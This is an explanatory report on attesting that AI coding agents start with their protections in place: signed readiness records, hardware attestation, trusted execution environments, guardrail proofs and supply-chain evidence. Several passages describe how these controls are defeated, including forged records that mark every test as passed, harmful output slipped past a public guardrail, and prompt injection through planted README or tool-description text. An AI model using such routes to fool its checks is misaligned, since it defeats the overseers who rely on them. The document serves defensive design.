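The record can include digests in place of most of the content it omits. For example, a digest of the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) lets an investigator confirm which version was loaded without showing its text to everyone who reads the log. The company can keep the prompt itself in an archive with tighter access.

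This works only if outsiders can't guess the original data. Anyone with the digest of a six-digit code can compute the digests of all million possible codes and find the match. A short list of internal hostnames may be almost as easy to guess. The usual solution is to add a long random value, called a salt, to the data before computing the digest, and to keep the salt in the private archive. The company can later reveal the data and the salt to an auditor, who recomputes the digest. A salt that changes each time would prevent the dispatcher from comparing digests with approved values. A company that publishes its records might therefore use salted digests in the public copy and ordinary ones internally.

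A readiness record also lists the exact version of every validator, and Birkholz, Heldt and Steele warn that software versions in a record make it easier for attackers to target known flaws. A company can avoid publishing these details by registering only a hash of the record with the transparency log.

Another reason to exclude long text, according to their draft, is that a malicious instruction preserved in a record could affect an AI system later used to read the log. Tool descriptions are a likely source, since an MCP server's developer writes them and the company may never have read them. A digest identifies the description without repeating it.

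The archive must be kept for as long as the readiness records. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele compare log retention rules across several industries and countries, including the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems, and recommend keeping agent transcripts for at least 12 months. If a company kept readiness records for a year but deleted old policies after six months, an investigator examining an eight-month-old record would have a policy digest but no policy to check it against.

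## Why believe a record that the agent's own system signed?

A readiness record can pass all six of the dispatcher's checks and still be false. An intruder with administrator rights on the machine that hosts the coding agent could replace the startup check with a program that runs no tests. The program would copy the approved digests into a new record, mark every test "pass", add the dispatcher's nonce and request a signature in the usual way. The dispatcher would then find a valid signature from a trusted key, a fresh nonce, the right instance, approved digests and a pass for every test. Deriving the test identifiers from the nonce doesn't help, because the intruder can compute them too and add matching denials to the audit log.

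A startup check can sign a false record even when no intruder has tampered with the system. If it tests a sandbox that it launched itself, while the agent's commands run directly on the host, it will sign a false record every time it runs. The signature will be valid, just as it would be if an intruder had caused the false record.

### A logbook and a flight recorder

Sokolov (2026) argues in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that the software under suspicion is the same software that fills in the signed records of what an agent did, who authorized it and what resulted. Suppose an operator has told a regulator that it runs a particular audited model. If somebody swaps the model, or changes the host to disable a safety filter, the records can still be complete and correctly signed.

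Sokolov compares such records to an aircraft crew's logbook. The crew may be careful and honest, but investigators also want the flight data recorder, because its manufacturer built and sealed it and the crew can't alter it. For agents, the remedy is to keep the signed record and add hardware evidence that the operator can't rewrite. The hardware signs a measurement of the software on the machine, and an independent party compares that measurement with the expected value. The hardware also signs a digest of the agent's record, so nobody can pair a genuine measurement with a different record. The agent's record is still necessary because a measurement of the machine doesn't show who authorized an action.

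### Who produces the evidence and who checks it

The remedy is a form of remote attestation, in which one machine produces evidence about its own state for another machine to check. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (Internet Engineering Task Force, RFC 9334, 2023), sets out a common vocabulary for it. The document is informational, so it defines roles and messages but no protocol that a product could comply with.

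| Role | What it does | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The machine that runs the coding agent and its startup check |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with expected values and issues a result | A checking service on another machine |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The dispatcher, which decides whether to send work |
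| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected values, called reference values | The release process, which computes the approved digests |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware and its signing key | The manufacturer of the processor or security chip |

So far the dispatcher has been both verifier and relying party, which the RFC allows. Separating the roles helps once hardware is involved, because each manufacturer has its own evidence format and certificates. A single checking service can handle them all, and the dispatcher then needs only that service's public key.

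The RFC also divides the attester into two parts. The target environment is the software being checked, and the attesting environment measures it and signs the result. Birkholz and colleagues assume enough isolation between the two that the target can't forge evidence about itself. This isolation can be as weak as the ordinary separation between two processes or as strong as a dedicated chip. When the startup check runs inside the agent's own container, there is no isolation, and an intruder needs to compromise only that container to forge a record.

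### Measured boot

The way to avoid self-reporting is to have each piece of software measured by one that started earlier. Computers with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and measurements, can do this from the moment they switch on. For the coding agent's host, the process could go as follows:

1. Code in read-only memory computes the digest of the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system, and sends it to the TPM. Only then does it start the bootloader.
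2. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system.
3. The kernel does the same for the agent's container image, the startup check and the policy file.
4. The verifier sends a nonce. The TPM signs the nonce and the accumulated measurements with a key that stays in the chip. The signed result is called a quote.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the reference values.

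The TPM stores measurements in registers that software can't set directly. Software can only extend a register, which replaces its value with a digest of the old value and the new measurement:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

This is the same construction as the hash-chained log, so the final value depends on all the measurements and their order. The registers that record the boot process reset only when the machine restarts.

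Each program must measure the next one before starting it, because a modified program could report a false digest for itself. Suppose an intruder modifies the bootloader so that it starts a modified kernel but sends the TPM the genuine kernel's digest. The code in read-only memory has already recorded the modified bootloader's digest, and the bootloader can't erase that entry, so the quote will fail the comparison. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to trust its manufacturer.

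Under measured boot, a machine with modified software still starts normally, and the intruder succeeds unless somebody compares the quote with the reference values and acts on a mismatch.

Sokolov tested how a quote is bound to an agent's record, using a software emulator of a TPM. One register held a placeholder digest for the model, not a hash of an actual model file. Each quote included a digest of the agent's outcome and a fresh nonce. With the expected software and a fresh nonce, the quote passed. When Sokolov changed the model's digest, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched. An old quote failed against a new nonce, and a forged outcome failed against a genuine quote. The experiment shows that the protocol can distinguish these cases, but it provides no evidence about the security of real chips because the emulator is ordinary software.

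If the coding agent calls a model on a provider's servers, a TPM on the company's machine can't measure that model. The model identifier in the readiness record would therefore still depend on what the provider reports.

### Trusted execution environments

Measured boot has two practical drawbacks. The verifier needs reference values for everything on the host, including firmware the company may not control. An administrator can also change a program in memory after boot, and the registers won't show it.

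A trusted execution environment reduces both problems by protecting a smaller area. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, each protect a virtual machine from the host that runs it. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never has, and it measures the initial contents before the first instruction runs. Software inside can request a signed report that contains the measurement and a short field that the software fills in. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with the reference value. Operators can rent such machines, and *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) notes that all three major cloud providers offer SEV-SNP.

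For the coding agent, the company could put the startup check inside the protected virtual machine and place the readiness record's digest in the report's free field. Replacing the startup check would change the measurement, and the virtual machine prevents an intruder from reading or altering the check while it runs. The verifier therefore has good reason to believe the approved startup check produced this record.

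The tests can still mislead if the host controls what they observe. All the virtual machine's network traffic passes through the host, so a hostile administrator could block the test request to mirror.example.org at 9:00 and open the network at 9:05. The unmodified startup check would accurately report that the request was blocked. The company can avoid this by enforcing the egress rules inside the protected environment, so that the measurement covers the code that applies them.

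### Proof that a guardrail ran

People who use another company's agent over the internet can't inspect it, and the company may want to keep its prompts secret. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way to show these users that a particular guardrail, or validator, ran before they received a response. The paper appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML.

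The system consists of a public wrapper program and the developer's private agent. The wrapper contains the guardrail and its settings, and handles the agent's inputs, outputs and, where relevant, tool calls. The trusted execution environment starts with only the wrapper, which the platform measures. The wrapper then loads the agent as a secret input. Anyone can build the wrapper from its published source and compute the expected measurement, which reveals nothing about the agent.

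Each proof also covers one particular response. If a user sends the input x and the agent produces the response r, the wrapper computes

d = H(x, r)

and requests a signed document that contains both d and the measurement. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one and recomputes d. If the developer changed a word of the response after the guardrail had approved it, the two values of d would differ.

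Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with GPT-5.1 as its model, and ran it in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. When the enclave starts, a script isolates its network, starts the proxies, registers the guardrail and launches the agent. The agent can reach its model only through a server inside the enclave, which applies the guardrail to all traffic between them. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, users could request the signed document in the chat. That version left the user's input out of d, so a dishonest developer could present a genuine answer to one question as the answer to another.

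To test the verification, the researchers changed the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the signed document 100 times and the response 100 times. The checks detected every change.

Running in the enclave slowed the agent down. Its average response time rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds on one set of prompts and from 1.93 to 2.41 on another. The guardrails slowed by a similar proportion, with a content filter going from 0.42 to 0.55 seconds and a fact-checking tool from 16.0 to 20.4. Producing the signed document added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small ordinary machine that could otherwise run OpenClaw, mainly because the enclave has to hold its whole software system in memory. A company would probably accept paying about $140 a month instead of $8 for one important agent, but might not for hundreds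 of small ones.

Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. The guardrail can make mistakes, and the content filter in their experiments caught only 54% of unsafe text. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can also study it and design an agent that gets harmful responses past it, each with a valid proof. They suggest that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the community regards as best practice. They expect the community to base that judgment on research, shared benchmarks and the results of simulated attacks.

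A more important limit for a coding agent is that the platform doesn't measure the private agent, so the guarantee fails if the agent can run commands inside the enclave and interfere with the wrapper. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part to prompts and other material that can't execute. A coding agent has to execute commands, so its shell would need a separate sandbox, and the startup check would have to test that commands in the sandbox can't reach the wrapper.

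The proof also covers only what happens in the enclave. The content filter and GPT-5.1 each ran on an outside service. The measured code specifies which service the wrapper calls and can check that it has connected to the genuine one, but users still have to trust that service to run the stated model. They also have to trust Amazon, whose software measures the enclave and protects the signing keys.

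### Binding a policy to its inputs

A readiness record identifies the effective policy by its digest but doesn't show how the policy came about. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) links the policy to its origin. It was designed for regulatory sandboxes, controlled environments where regulators can observe an AI system before its release. It runs an agent in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX and the models on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor with similar protection.

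KNOX creates a new policy for each task. Before the agent has seen any outside content, a planning model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls it expects, in order. KNOX then adds the system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) those tools need, the files they may use, any applicable privacy laws and the conditions for stopping. It computes one digest over the request, the description of what each tool needs, the laws and the resulting policy, and signs that digest inside the protected environment. A regulator can check that the policy came from that request, and nobody can substitute a more permissive policy later.

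The coding agent's startup check could borrow this idea. It could sign a single digest of the company's settings, the project's settings, the agent software's version and the merged policy, and also list each input's digest in the record. When the stray project file added paste.example.net, the policy's digest showed only that something had changed. With a digest for each input, an investigator could see at once that the change came from the project's settings.

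While the task runs, a monitor compares each tool call with the policy. Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three models from different developers on a pool of 400 test cases, based on a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. The tools returned placeholder responses. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every one that matched it. An exact comparison of digests should produce this result, so the test mainly confirms that the comparison works as intended.

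Two other results are more informative. In 100 cases with forbidden system calls, the monitor alone stopped 74% and missed the rest because it couldn't observe everything a running tool did. Operating-system restrictions stopped the remaining 26%. KNOX uses a language model to judge compliance with privacy laws, and this was less reliable. KNOX blocked all the unlawful disclosures by two of the three tested models but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it allowed 90% to 96% of the lawful ones.

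Creating and signing the policy took about 4.5 milliseconds, at most 0.1% of the planning time. All the checks together added less than 0.5% overhead to a task. These figures exclude the overhead of the trusted execution environment.

The hardware's report covers the software that the virtual machine started with, but not the system-call restrictions that KNOX sets up for each task. This gap is important for startup checks because a regulator can confirm which restrictions the policy required, but can't tell from the hardware report alone whether they were installed. Duddu and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding the installed restrictions to a measurement register that software can extend at runtime. Even then, only a negative test would show directly that the restrictions work.

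KNOX's exact plans would also be too rigid for most coding work. An agent that must read a bug report and search the code can't list its commands in advance, and KNOX would block a useful command that wasn't in the plan. Duddu and colleagues accept some loss of usefulness because regulators want to see how often an agent departs from its plan, but a company using an agent to fix bugs would need looser rules.

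### An agent with the right identity can still misbehave

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) questions how much an agent's identity can prove. It considers agents on shared scientific computers, where an attacker can hide instructions in a data file. An agent that follows those instructions still has its user's valid login and permissions, so it passes every identity check while sending data to the attacker.

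The same reasoning applies to measurements taken when software loads. An instruction planted in a README file changes neither the agent's program nor its policy, so every digest matches before and after the agent reads it. A hardware-signed readiness record is therefore evidence that the protections were in place when work began. Whether those protections can contain an agent that has started acting against its user depends on how good they are.

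### What a self-signed record is still good for

A startup check on the same machine as the agent can detect many simple failures, such as a renamed policy file or a network left open after debugging. Nobody is trying to hide these mistakes. The objection to self-signed records applies when somebody has a reason to deceive, or when the fault affects the startup check as well as the agent.

A simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) supports this reply. Before an agent handled a request from another organization, the software compared the agent's model, one of its tools and its system prompt with the approved versions. This check ran in the same process as the rest of the simulation and didn't sign its result. Nguyen and Husain write that a signature "would add nothing here", because no separate, untrusted party produced the measurements. The check still raised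 the share of attacks stopped from 0% to 100% for swapped models, from 81% to 100% for tampered tools and from 27% to 100% for altered system prompts. Without the check, attacks failed only when the model refused to carry them out.

These were deliberate attacks, so a simple local check can catch some hostile changes as well as mistakes. The check worked because the simulated attackers changed the agent but not the checking code. A real intruder with control of the host could change both.

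An honest mistake can also affect both the startup check and the agent. If they use the same faulty code to merge settings, both will produce the same wrong policy, and comparing them won't reveal the error. A self-report can also miss a mistake because it measures the wrong thing. The dashboard for Microsoft's toolkit, for example, showed an agent as "governed" with no policies loaded. Known-answer tests help because they compare the results with what people decided beforehand the policy should allow.

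### Four kinds of evidence compared

Companies can produce a readiness record in four ways. The table assumes that each startup check includes the positive and negative tests from the earlier sections.

| How the company produces the evidence | Failures it can detect | What a reader must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own system signs the record | Missing or outdated policies, disconnected validators, a sandbox that didn't start, and later changes to the record | The startup check, the agent's software, the host and its administrators | Little more than the time the tests take |
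| A separate service on the same host signs the record | The same failures, and forgery by an agent or attacker that can't get out of the agent's container | The host's operating system, its administrators and the isolation between the service and the agent | Another service to maintain and a key to protect |
| Another machine tests the agent's system | Behavior that contradicts the record and is visible from outside, such as a connection that should have failed | The outside tester, and that the host treats tests and real work alike | A second machine, test servers and some delay |
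| Hardware measures the software and signs the result | Changes to any measured code, including changes by the host's administrators | The manufacturer or cloud provider, the reference values, the measured code and the machine's physical security | Special machines, slower responses and new reference values after each update |

A separate signing service could read the proxy's log, query the operating system for the user the agent runs as, and confirm that the container has no extra permissions. If the service doesn't make such checks itself, it protects the key but adds no evidence about the tests.

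Outside tests work best for network rules. The company can place a test server on its internal network and instruct the agent's machine to connect to it. If the connection arrives, the record's claim that the egress rules block internal addresses is false, whoever signed it. But a test server can't show whether the agent can read a forbidden file. A hostile administrator might also recognize the tests and block only those connections, so the company should vary their timing and make them look like ordinary work. It is better to enforce the egress rules on a separate machine that all of the agent's traffic must pass through. The agent's machine then can't switch the rules off, and the company can test them without relying on that machine's reports.

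How much hardware evidence slows an agent depends heavily on the design. Jin and colleagues' agent generated responses 25% to 38% more slowly, but a company that runs its own model on recent graphics processors may lose much less speed. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on one machine with eight processors. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their speed, while standard software with unsuitable settings lost 30% to 40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai. They didn't measure how long a protected machine takes to start or to produce its attestation.

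Signing many records need not add much time. KNOX generates a signing key inside the protected environment at startup and has the hardware certify the public key. The hardware attestation takes about 4 milliseconds, and each later signature with the certified key takes about 0.1 milliseconds. A startup check could use the same arrangement to sign a fresh record for every dispatcher.

Strong evidence of one kind doesn't replace the others. The hardware can confirm that the approved startup check ran, but if the check never tests IPv6, it will miss an open IPv6 connection. Trying to connect from the agent's shell to an outside test server could find it. For a company that mainly wants to catch its own mistakes, a separate signing service and a few outside tests are probably enough.

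Customers and regulators who doubt the company have more reason to ask for hardware evidence, because the company controls the signing service and the outside tester. They should also ask who has physical access to the machine. KNOX excludes physical attacks from its guarantees, and Duddu and colleagues cite recent attacks that leaked secrets from trusted execution environments through a device inserted between the processor and its memory. An attacker who obtained the key that signs the measurements could sign false ones. A company could try this on a computer in its own building to deceive its customers.

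One possible defense is to accept evidence only from machines in known, guarded places. RFC 9334 describes a similar arrangement, in which an owner endorses only its own devices because physical possession makes some attacks possible. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes endorsement by organizations to reduce the risk of physical attacks. A customer could then require a cloud provider to vouch that the machine is in its data center, but the customer would have to trust the provider's staff and physical security as well as the chip.

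## How does startup attestation fit into software supply-chain practice?

A readiness record identifies the coding agent's software by the digest of its container image. The digest can show that the machine started the approved image, but not who wrote the code in it, whether anyone reviewed that code, or which outside packages it includes. Evidence about those questions comes from the software supply chain, the steps that turn source code into a running program. Companies can already sign statements about each step, and the readiness record adds another signed statement at the end.

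Suppose the company is preparing a new release of the coding agent. An engineer has fixed a bug in the validator, and a colleague has reviewed the change. A build service will package the agent's software, the validator and the startup check into one image. The company runs the model on its own servers, using weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that another developer published.

### From a reviewed commit to a signed image

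Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification for this kind of evidence. Its current version, 1.2, dates from November 2025 and adds a Source Track, which covers how a project writes, reviews and manages its code (SLSA, 2025).

The fix to the validator enters the company's repository as a Git commit, whose digest identifies the exact code and its history. The source control system, or a tool that monitors it, signs a statement about the commit. The statement can record whether the repository's protections were on, whether the change met the review requirements, and which accounts took part, but not whether the reviewer understood the change.

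The build service then fetches the commit, builds the image and signs the provenance. The provenance contains the image's digest and lists the build's inputs, including the commit's digest. It also identifies the build service and the workflow (the script of build steps).

Provenance is stronger evidence at higher SLSA build levels. Level 1 requires only that provenance exist. It can catch a mistake, such as a build from the wrong commit, but it is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the provenance. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from influencing one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps. Malicious code in a Level 3 build therefore can't easily sign false provenance, just as the coding agent can't forge a readiness record when a separate service holds the key.

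The release workflow also signs the image through Sigstore, so the company doesn't have to store a private key. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) explains the method for agent cards, the documents agents use to introduce themselves to one another. The build service gives the workflow a token that proves the workflow's identity. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for minutes, that ties a new signing key to that workflow. The workflow signs the card, records the signature in a transparency log called Rekor, and discards the private key so that a later intruder can't steal it.

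An attacker can get a Sigstore certificate too, so the verifier still has to check that the signer is the one it expects. The model verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the expected identity as an input.

The verifier should also refer to the image by its digest, not by a tag such as `coding-agent:latest`, because anyone with write access to the image registry can point a tag at a different image. *Verified Builds*, a guide to these tools, warns that verifying a tag verifies only the image it points to at that moment. If the launcher fetches the image by tag a minute later, it may get a different one.

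### Component lists and model weights

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software. When researchers discover a flaw in a common library, the company can search its SBOMs to see whether the coding agent includes it. Provenance is a poor substitute because it doesn't have to list every dependency or give version numbers.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* in July 2026 to replace guidance from 2021. The additions include a hash for each component, the SBOM author's signature, and the stage at which the author generated the SBOM. For the coding agent, an SBOM generated from the finished image is better evidence of what will run than one generated from source code, because the build may add packages.

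CISA leaves extra elements for AI systems out of scope, but the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had proposed a voluntary set in May. The group suggests listing each model's producer, version and hash, and any earlier model it derives from. Another element describes security controls, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs, but the group doesn't ask anyone to test whether a particular deployment has switched them on. The group also considered an element for a system's autonomy, which could help estimate the damage from a compromise. It left this out partly because jurisdictions may treat autonomy differently.

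A model's hash in an SBOM is useful only if it matches the developer's genuine files. The team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it, as the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) points out. The foundation's AI working group therefore developed a tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the tool's first full version in April 2025. OpenSSF (2025) published a specification in June, OpenSSF Model Signing, so that other tools can use the same format.

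NVIDIA signs the models it publishes this way. The developer makes a manifest that lists every file of the model with its digest, then signs the whole bundle once. The signature covers the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into pieces for the model), so nobody can replace one of them unnoticed. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still the latest version in May 2026, labels the signing tool "alpha".

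If the company quantizes the model, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, every digest of the weights changes and the developer's signature no longer matches. The company has to verify the original files first, then sign its own statement linking the old digests to the new ones.

### Checking the evidence before launch

These signatures protect the company only if something verifies them and can stop a launch. A deployment check does this before the container starts. In Kubernetes it can run as an admission controller, a program that reviews each request to create a workload and can refuse it.

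The check can then sign a summary of what it verified, so that other programs don't have to repeat the work. SLSA calls this a verification summary attestation. It contains the image's digest, the result, and the digests of the policy and the evidence that the check used.

| Item | Who signs it | What the signer asserts | Digest that links it to other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source statement | The source control system or a tool that monitors it | This commit met the repository's rules | The commit's digest, which the provenance lists as an input |
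| Build provenance | The build service | This workflow built this image from this commit | The image's digest |
| Image signature | The release workflow, through Sigstore | This workflow released this image | The image's digest |
| SBOM | The company, as the list's author | The image and model have these components | The image's digest and the digest of the model's manifest |
| Model signature | The model's developer | These files make up this model | The digest of the model's manifest |
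| Deployment summary | The company's deployment check | The evidence above satisfied this deployment policy | The image's digest and the digest of each piece of evidence |
| Readiness record | The signing service for the startup check | This instance loaded these settings and passed these tests | The image's digest, the manifest's digest and the effective policy's digest |

An investigator can follow the digests backward from the readiness record. The record contains the image's digest, which leads to the provenance. The provenance contains the commit's digest, which leads to the source statement and the accounts that reviewed the change. If the readiness record also contains the deployment summary's digest, the investigator can find the exact evidence the company relied on that day.

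The deployment policy has to include the links between source statements and build provenance. Otherwise, the check might accept a valid source statement for one commit and valid provenance for an image built from another. A guest post for SLSA (2025) shows how to prevent this, using synthetic statements about a real JavaScript package. Its policy requires the build's input to match the commit in the source statement, and the released package to match the build's output. Users then check only the signed summary and can reject it if it is older than a set limit, such as 24 hours.

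A second guest post for SLSA (2025) describes a working release of Fritoto, a joke program that reports whether software was built on a Friday. The final summary rates the source and the build image at Level 3, but the program itself at Level 2 because the demonstration generates its provenance inside the build job. A company that reported only the highest rating would overstate the evidence.

The Fritoto release also shows a good way to handle exceptions. A scan found two known flaws, which the project's developers had planted for the demonstration. The release engineers signed statements that neither flaw was exploitable in Fritoto, and the policy then allowed the release. The coding agent's operator could handle "not applicable" results the same way, by having a named person sign the reason for each one.

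Red Hat's software for managing agents on Kubernetes verifies agent cards in a similar way. It has an audit mode that reports failures without blocking, so teams can find broken signatures before enforcement begins. Even with enforcement on, it accepts cards that have no Sigstore signature so that older agents keep working during the transition. An intruder could therefore remove a signature instead of forging one. A company should set a date after which a missing signature counts as a failure. Red Hat's library for signing agent cards, *sigstore-a2a*, isn't ready for production, since it carries a warning that nobody has audited the code.

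### What remains open until startup

Build evidence describes what the company shipped, but much of what determines the coding agent's behavior comes later, when the launcher starts the container. The launcher supplies credentials and environment variables, and the host supplies the sandbox and perhaps the egress rules. The policy engine downloads its rules from a server, and the project folder may add its own settings. Two containers with the same image digest can therefore allow the agent to do very different things.

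SLSA's list of supply-chain threats ends with an example from this stage, in which an attacker uses default credentials to read sensitive data. The specification states that SLSA does not address that threat.

The company can narrow the gap by treating some settings as software. It can keep policy version 42 in a repository, require review for every change, and give the policy its own signed provenance. The deployment check could then verify the policy's origin as well as the image's. But the effective policy exists only after the agent's software has merged all its sources, and a build service cannot sign changes that engineers make to network rules after the build.

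The SLSA specification advises companies to require explicit attestations about software and not to infer security from a platform's configuration. It argues that such configurations are "almost impossible to get right and keep right". SLSA applies this principle to build systems and package registries, but the principle also supports testing an agent's sandbox and egress rules at startup, since they are configurations too.

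### One fault for each kind of evidence

An attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users downloaded software from Codecov, a company that makes tools for measuring test coverage. According to SLSA, provenance would have shown that the file didn't come from the expected source and build process.

An intruder with stolen registry credentials could do the same to the coding agent by uploading an image whose validator allows any command that contains a secret phrase. If the release process takes its approved digest from the registry after the upload, the startup check will compare the malicious image with itself. The validator will also pass every known-answer test, since none of the tests contains the phrase. The deployment check can still stop the launch, because the intruder has no provenance from the company's build service for that image.

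Only the startup check catches a network left open after debugging. The commit, image, SBOM and model are all genuine, so every signature check passes. But the agent's test request to mirror.example.org succeeds when it should be blocked, so the startup check keeps the agent from receiving work.

An attack in May 2026 would probably have passed both checks. SLSA (2026) describes how attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a group of JavaScript projects. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages. The attackers ran code inside the project's real release workflow and used its signing identity. The provenance was valid and correctly identified the repository, the workflow and the build service, so a check for the expected builder would have passed too.

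SLSA's maintainers corrected some reports that the packages had Level 3 provenance, because the build platform met only Level 2. The platform allowed one workflow run to influence a later one and exposed the signing identity to code in the build, both of which Level 3 forbids.

Higher SLSA levels would not solve the general problem, because a secure build service will still build malicious source code. SLSA's maintainers recommend further controls, such as having an independent party rebuild the software and compare the results. They also recommend an alert when a failed workflow publishes a package, which would have caught this attack within minutes. If the coding agent's image had contained one of these packages, the startup check would have detected it only if the malicious code disabled a protection that the check tests. Working egress rules might still have stopped the code from sending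 out stolen data.

### Independent evidence before a deployment

The company might eventually want the coding agent to deploy its own fixes. It could let the agent request a deployment but not carry one out, as *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes. The model comes from professions such as medicine, where institutions require independent evidence before a consequential act rather than monitor the person's reasoning. For example, a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid license and a check for drug interactions.

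In the paper's software example, a deployment works as follows:

1. The agent tells a policy hub that it wants to deploy. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the statements it requires.
2. The agent sends the identifier to three independent services, which handle testing, code review and security scanning. Each service signs its findings with its own key, together with the identifier and an expiry time.
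3. The agent brings the statements to the hub. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and confirms that no statement is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed policy. All tests must pass and cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers must approve, no review comment may remain unresolved, and the scan must find no critical or high-severity flaws.
5. If the request satisfies the policy, the hub deploys the software or gives the agent a signed permission for that one action. It records the decision and the evidence in a log.

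The agent carries the evidence but can't forge it, because it doesn't hold the services' keys. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a prototype and illustrates the model with worked examples.

The hub has better reason to trust these statements than a readiness record signed by the agent's own system. The testing service runs the tests itself, so an intruder on the agent's machine can't change the result. An intruder would have to compromise a separate service for each false statement. The evidence is also fresh for every deployment, whereas the coding agent's readiness record lasts eight hours.

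None of the three services can observe the agent's machine. They can establish that the new code passed its tests, but not that the agent's sandbox is on or that its validator is connected. The hub could require a readiness record as a fourth statement, preferably signed by a service outside the agent's control.

The arrangement also depends on the agent having no other way to deploy. If someone leaves a release token in the agent's environment, the agent can skip the hub. The startup check tests that such credentials are absent, so a hub would make that test more important.

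Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges several limits of the model. One compromised service undermines every condition it covers. A fact can change between the check and the deployment, and a short expiry time only reduces this risk. An agent could also pursue a harmful goal through a series of steps that each satisfy the policy. Collecting several statements takes time, so the model is a poor fit for routine actions.

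A company would also need to link this evidence to its chain of digests. The testing service's example statement contains the request's identifier and the test results, but no commit or image digest. Unless something else ties the identifier to one image, the service could test one version and the hub could deploy another. Adding the image's digest to every statement would prevent this.

### Drafts and adopted standards

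In *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, Sharif (2026) proposes a chain of signed statements that begins earlier and ends later than the coding agent's. The developer signs a digest of the training data, then of the weights, then of any quantized copy. For a quantized copy, the developer also records how far each layer's weights differ from the originals, because an unusually large difference may indicate tampering. The operator signs a statement about each deployment, and the deployment signs every answer the model gives. Each statement contains the digest of the previous one, so a reader can trace an answer back to the training data.

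The deployment statement is the closest to a readiness record. It ties the weights' digest to the key that will sign the model's answers, and it can include evidence from the hardware. It has no fields for a policy, validators, a sandbox or egress rules, so it could show which model the coding agent uses but not what restrictions the agent runs under.

Sharif's document is not a standard but an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Its "Standards Track" label refers to what Sharif hopes it will become. Its expiry date was 2 October 2026. The format that Birkholz, Heldt and Steele propose for agent transcripts is also a draft, and it mainly concerns what an agent does after startup.

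Neither SLSA 1.2 nor the component lists from CISA and the G7 define a readiness record for agents. The nearest idea in SLSA's current work is a draft Build Environment track, which covers the machines that build software. According to SLSA's *Current activities*, the track would require a build service to compare a machine's initial state with known good values, using measurements from the hardware, though the requirements may still change significantly. A company that followed all these documents would still have to design its own readiness record and agree on its meaning with any outside party that relies on it.

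## What should happen when a check fails or settings change after startup?

A check protects a deployment only if something acts on a failure. The deployment can fail closed, which means stopping, or fail open, which means continuing without the protection. Makers of coding agents have chosen different defaults, so an operator who hasn't looked up a product's default may be assuming the wrong one.

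### What current products do by default

Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed by default if its sandbox can't start. According to Anthropic, setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes it exit at startup instead, including on every Windows machine that runs it directly. A company that uses both Windows and other operating systems therefore has to exempt those machines from the setting or move their users to WSL2 or a container.

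If the operating system can't enforce the requested policy, the local sandbox in GitHub's Copilot app stops with an error instead of running the shell unsandboxed. Convective, which dates the sandbox's release to 23 September 2026, reports this behavior, and GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* confirms it. The failure can come late because the app accepts the settings without checking for support until the first sandboxed shell starts. An agent might read files for twenty minutes before its first command fails. A startup check that runs one harmless command would reveal the failure earlier. Other Copilot clients may behave differently, since GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* lists a `failIfUnavailable` setting.

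Copilot's sandbox, like Claude Code's, is off until a user or administrator turns it on, so either product can run unsandboxed even when nothing has failed.

An agent that can't fetch its policies must also either continue or exit. If Claude Code can't fetch an organization's settings at startup, it usually continues with the copy from the last successful fetch. On a machine that has never fetched them, it continues with only the settings stored on the device, according to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings*. An organization can make it exit instead with the `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* described a similar default for the coding agent Codex. If the fetch failed and Codex had no valid saved copy, it continued without an organization's centrally managed rules.

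### The case for each default

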